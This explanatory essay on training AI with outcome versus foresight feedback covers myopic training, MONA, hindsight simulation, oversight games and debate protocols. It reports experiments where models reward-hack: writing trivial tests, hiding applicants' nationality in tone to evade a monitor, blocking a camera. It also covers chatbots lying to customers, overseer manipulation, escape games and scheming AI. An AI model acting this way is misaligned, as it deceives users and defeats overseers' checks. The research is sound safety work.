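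EU member states do not have to let companies defend themselves by showing that a defect was undiscoverable. A state that already holds companies liable for such defects can keep its rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A new rule must be limited to specific categories of product, be proportionate and serve the public interest. The state must notify the Commission of it and wait up to six months for an opinion. A defect could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another, even if everyone agrees that no overseer could have found it.

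## Choosing what feedback to train an AI on

Developers may use the result of one vaccine order to train the AI that proposes them, so that result can influence many later orders. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI's actions and adjust the AI so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. The reward can depend on what happened after the action (outcome feedback) or on how good the action looked to an overseer before anyone saw the results (foresight feedback, as in Christiano's approval-directed agents).

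In the earlier example, a full order for strain A is worth 100 if strain A spreads and −100 if strain B does, a split order is always worth 30, and strain A has an 80% chance of spreading. An overseer giving foresight feedback would reward the full order with its average value, 60, so the AI could learn straight away that the full order is worth more on average than the split order. With outcome feedback, the reward for a full order would also average 60, but would be 100 in some winters and −100 in others. It would take about 29 winters for the average advantage of 30 to be twice its standard error.

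But foresight feedback depends on the accuracy of the overseer's forecast. An overseer who thought that strain A had a 60% chance would give the full order a reward of only 20, and the AI would learn to split the order every year. Outcome feedback would eventually correct that mistake, while foresight feedback would repeat it until the overseer's forecasts improved.

Unresolved future facts are therefore a weaker reason to use outcome feedback than they seem. Over many winters, the AI learns from the results only what it would have learned from the best February forecasts. Outcome feedback is more useful when the overseer's forecasts are poor and the results show a pattern that the overseer missed.

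### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated whether to train AI systems on foresight feedback alone. They called this myopic training, because the AI learns to maximize only the reward for its next action.

Ngo thought that giving up observed results was a serious handicap. Suppose an AI sends an email whose value becomes clear only when the reply arrives. With outcome feedback, the overseer can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, and training passes the credit back to the email. With foresight feedback, the overseer has to judge the email as soon as the AI sends it. Ngo argued that the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the AI, perhaps much more so, to do this well for every action. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players, needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo estimated that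 its developers would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move.

Shah replied that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on it. If the overseer doesn't predict them, the AI must, and developers can't yet trust an AI to choose according to what people consider good. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades need some prediction either way. Even with recursive forecasting, which replaces one distant prediction with a chain of short ones, there is no real result to observe until the end.

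Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward can make disastrous behaviour score well, while a small error in an overseer's approval probably won't. In a well-known experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept going round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. An overseer who had judged each move would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo answered that any approval scheme has an equivalent scheme of ordinary rewards. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the overseer's approval of action *a* in situation *s*, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Developers could instead give the reward

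*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation).

When the AI adds up these rewards over time, each later approval mostly cancels against the amount subtracted one step earlier. This leaves the approval of the first action, minus a penalty for each later action with less than the highest approval. The AI therefore does best by always taking the most approved action, as under myopic training. Any gain in safety must come from what the overseer approves of, not from the short horizon. Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to convert approvals into rewards, because the AI would then have to work out again which actions were good.

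The equivalence fails if the AI can interfere with its training, for example by manipulating the overseer. Ngo argued that myopic training would not prevent manipulation either. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in its own prediction and is swayed by it. If the overseer's predictions were too vague to sway it, they would also be too vague for it to reward an AI for making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

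Shah's best answer was that the overseer can be stronger than the AI it trains, because it can be a slow combination of people and AI systems, while the AI in training has to be fast. Such an overseer might judge an action by something other than its likely results, such as whether the reasoning behind it is sound. He conceded that training an AI more intelligent than its overseer would probably require a focus on consequences. Both agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee an AI that thinks only about the short term.

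Ngo's objection is strongest when an AI has skills that its overseer lacks, as in Go. It is weak for the flu strain, because a strong overseer can forecast the strain as well as the AI can. Shah's worry about exploitable rewards matters more for the vaccine's potency, because an AI could learn to pass the delivery test without supplying a working vaccine.

### MONA

Shah later helped to develop a method that uses foresight feedback in practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards,

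*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

MONA instead trains it to choose the action that maximizes

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The AI can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The approval must not depend on what the action led to. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, allow the overseer to use the AI's explanation, a prediction market or thousands of hours of research to judge the action. They rule out checking the result because an AI might take a harmless-looking step that sets up a later trick. If the trick produces good-looking results, an overseer who sees them will reward the first step without understanding its purpose. When the results are hidden, the overseer will reward that step only if its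 purpose makes sense.

MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns high rewards through several steps that together do something its developers don't want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods in each comparison.

In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another for passing them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better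 on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to that limit. The ordinary model exceeded it by describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and a monitor looking for references to nationality rarely flagged this.

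In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary model for referring to nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The model therefore probably didn't learn to hide it because of the monitor.

The third task was a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did this 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

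These experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive for tricks that the overseer doesn't notice. But the researchers designed the tasks so that such tricks would appear and be easy for them to see. Two of the tasks had only two steps, and the third was a toy problem. MONA also doesn't address tricks that take a single step, such as an answer that flatters the user.

### Imperfect foresight and brilliant moves

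An overseer's forecasts are never perfect, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the grid game. With larger errors, the fully myopic agent failed to complete the task more often. Letting it look several steps ahead restored its performance, and even with large errors, it did well at some horizon without blocking the camera. But an overseer who can't detect the trick would have trouble finding that horizon, because they couldn't tell when the agent had started to look too far ahead. In another comparison, very noisy approval led to more camera-blocking than no approval at all.

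Heath tested a more realistic kind of error by training a simple model to act as the overseer. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with a learned overseer, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath's agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results come from a single run.

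Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would produce the best possible behaviour if the overseer had perfect foresight. When the overseer's foresight is imperfect, MONA misses good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They say that learning such a move with MONA would be difficult, if not impossible. They consider this loss worth accepting for strongly superhuman systems whose rewards people can't trust, but in January 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems that existed then.

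### When approval depends on results

The ban on using observed results seems wasteful, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a compromise. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a second model, which they didn't train further, and used the reward for that model's loan decision as the approval. This prevented the AI in training from coordinating with its later self. But it still soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the second model's decisions.

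They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much the approval depends on results. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves only of actions that would help it do so. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate an action's value assuming the AI will continue the task. At the other end, the overseer waits until the whole plan has been carried out and rewards each step based on the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

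Asking a more powerful predictor can also mislead the overseer. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the AI will earn a high reward, without mentioning the trick. The overseer would then approve of the summary because of the trick.

A trusted predictor could cause the same problem in the earlier example of an additive that makes the vaccine's delivery test read too high. If the overseer asked whether the vaccine will pass the test, the accurate prediction would be yes. The overseer has to ask instead whether the vaccine will protect people. The choice of question matters more with a better predictor, because it will also predict the success of tricks that a weaker one would miss.

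### Showing the overseer a simulated result

Evaluators can also judge an action after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They wanted to stop AI systems from earning good ratings by raising false hopes.

The main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three options. If customers rate the conversation straight away, the chatbot can get a high rating by claiming that a television has 8K when none does. In hindsight simulation, the evaluator gives a rating only after another AI model has simulated what the customer buys and whether it meets the requirement. A false claim then no longer helps the chatbot's rating, provided the simulator works out the consequences without relying on what the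 chatbot said. This is true even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence them.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots with ratings from a language model that stood in for customers, then tested two of them with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
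| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. The model trained on hindsight also did better on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, it scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

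However, the television's resolution is a present fact that the simulator had access to, while nobody can yet know which flu strain will spread next winter. A simulator that gives strain A a 70% chance will show the evaluator an A winter in 70% of its runs and a B winter in the rest, so the average verdict across runs can be no better than the simulator's forecast. The simulator could still help an overseer who underestimates how bad a B winter would be for hospitals.

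Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback, even from a simulation, can bring back multi-step reward hacking, because an AI that acts out its whole plan in a perfect simulator has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They would rather keep foresight feedback and use other methods against single-step tricks. MONA can't prevent single-step tricks such as misleading a customer, so it and hindsight simulation address different problems. Hindsight simulation seems most useful for advice with fairly simple consequences, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated processes will need a more adaptive version.

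### How much depends on the strength of the overseer

Foresight feedback works better when the overseer can recognize more good plans and more bad ones. The games between a Guard and a more capable Houdini, described earlier, give some idea of how far overseers fall short. For the 400-point gap discussed there, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed in each game:

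| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the one culprit among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further against stronger systems. A longer chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours Guards so much that a Guard beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Against a system 800 points stronger, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. The success rate rises to 25% with two steps of 400 points and 33% with four steps of 200 points, then falls to 27% with eight steps of 100 points.

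In Mafia, Debate and Backdoor Code, the Guard is looking for something that is already settled. Engels and colleagues found that more capable Guards did better in Debate and Mafia. In one set of debates, the judge's ability mattered much more than the debaters'.

In Backdoor Code, more capable Guards did hardly any better than less capable ones. More capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their planted flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to notice. The Wargames result is the hardest to interpret, because a language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

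Whether a failure is detected therefore often depends on the overseer, although a more capable one helps more with some tasks than others. The exact percentages matter less, because the models in these games are well behind today's best and the results for chains were calculated rather than measured in experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debate gave the highest success rate, but it has a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime. She divides its possible factors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the false one could take any computer too long, so Alice wins if Bob has to identify it.

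Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob only has to give probabilities. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then breaks the question into smaller claims that together settle it.
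3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which of the smaller claims count as true, and these imply an answer to the larger question. Alice gains if the implied answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
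6. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and that judgement replaces the random draw.

For example, suppose Bob gives the main question a 40% chance of yes, but his probabilities for the smaller claims imply 70%. If Alice says 40% is too low, she gains 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on average, before the protocol scales the reward for that round. Bob loses the same amount, so he needs his probabilities to be consistent all the way down to something a person can check. Rewards grow from round to round, so anyone who lies early loses more than they gain if the other side can expose the lie later.

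In the prime number example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so she can't reliably name a claim for which 10% is too low. Bob no longer loses just because he can't find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold his own on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. The computation he needs grows very quickly with the number of claims in each step, so Alice is allowed only a few per step.

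An honest Alice is guaranteed to be able to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. If each of those studies has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance. An argument in which all 20 steps must hold is less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to 20%. The protocol may reject a correct argument of this kind because it can't distinguish the argument from a false one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

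These are theorems about idealized debaters, and they assume that the person's final judgement is right. They apply only to questions for which a checkable proof of yes or no exists. In February there is no such proof that strain B will spread, so even a long debate about it would end in a claim that nobody can check.

Debate can test the forecast instead. If Alice claims that February's evidence supports a 30% chance of strain B, she can break this into claims about how common the strain is and how often similar groups of viruses went on to spread. A person can check those claims against the records. If she has left out an unfavourable group, Bob can give her claim a low probability. The overseer then has more reason to trust the 30%, but doesn't learn which strain will spread.

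### Safety research that nobody can check

Feedback is hardest to choose for an AI that researches how to make its successors safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this research depends on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a much more capable one. An AI trained on human approval will learn to make mistakes that people don't notice.

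Another such task is combining evidence. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. The AI passes five tests, each of which an honest AI is four times as likely to pass as a scheming one. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one test, and the chance could still be 20%. The overall assessment could therefore be wrong by a factor of 200 even if every test result is correct. Using AIs as researchers could make this error more likely, because copies of one model share their training and probably their blind spots.

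Outcome feedback can't safely correct these errors. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the result that exposes a mistake might be a dangerous AI that people have already released. *Automated Alignment* describes two remaining options. Developers can train AI on tasks that people can check and hope it also does well on tasks they can't, or they can improve oversight. According to the paper, existing forms of debate probably can't handle correlated evidence yet.

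Whether a newly trained AI is scheming is a present fact, even if nobody knows how to measure it, so this argument doesn't depend on the future being open. Better oversight could therefore help a great deal in principle, but neither kind of feedback is currently a reliable way to train the overseer.

### What each view would do differently

People who think that many serious failures depend on an open future would put their effort into limiting the damage. Those who expect a strong predictor to foresee most failures would put it into improving the predictor. For the vaccine programme, their priorities might look like this:

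| | Many failures depend on the open future | A strong predictor would foresee most failures |
|---|---|---|
| What to fund | Spare supplies, faster production and more virus sampling | Better forecasters, debate and ways to find out what an AI knows |
| What to require before approval | A worst case the country can bear, or a way to change the plan | A risk below a set limit, according to a tested predictor |
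| What to count as success | Losses stay bearable in winters when the forecast is wrong | Plans fail about as often as predicted, and fewer avoidable flaws get through |
| What to train the AI on | Results from many plans, so that one lucky winter counts for little | The predictor's assessment, without the observed results |

The last row describes only a tendency. Someone who stresses the open future could still prefer foresight feedback because it doesn't punish an AI for bad luck, and someone who trusts predictors could still use results to check them.

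Both sides would ask for the supplier's test data and try to find out what the AI knows about it. They would also record forecasts before the outcome, approve plans in stages where early results are informative, and keep the AI away from the measurements that determine its rewards. Neither side would train an AI on the result of a single winter.

They differ most on where to spend the next unit of money, and the answer can change even between versions of the same plan. Suppose the government must place its order in February. With no evidence about the strain, its best choice is the split order, worth 30. The best possible forecast gives strain A an 80% chance, which makes a full order worth 60 on average. If the government knew the strain, its order would be worth 100. Better forecasting from the same evidence can therefore add up to 30, and knowing the strain would add another 40. If ordering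 for the wrong strain loses 1,000 instead of 100, the government should choose the split order even with the best forecast, so better forecasting adds nothing and knowing the strain would add 70.
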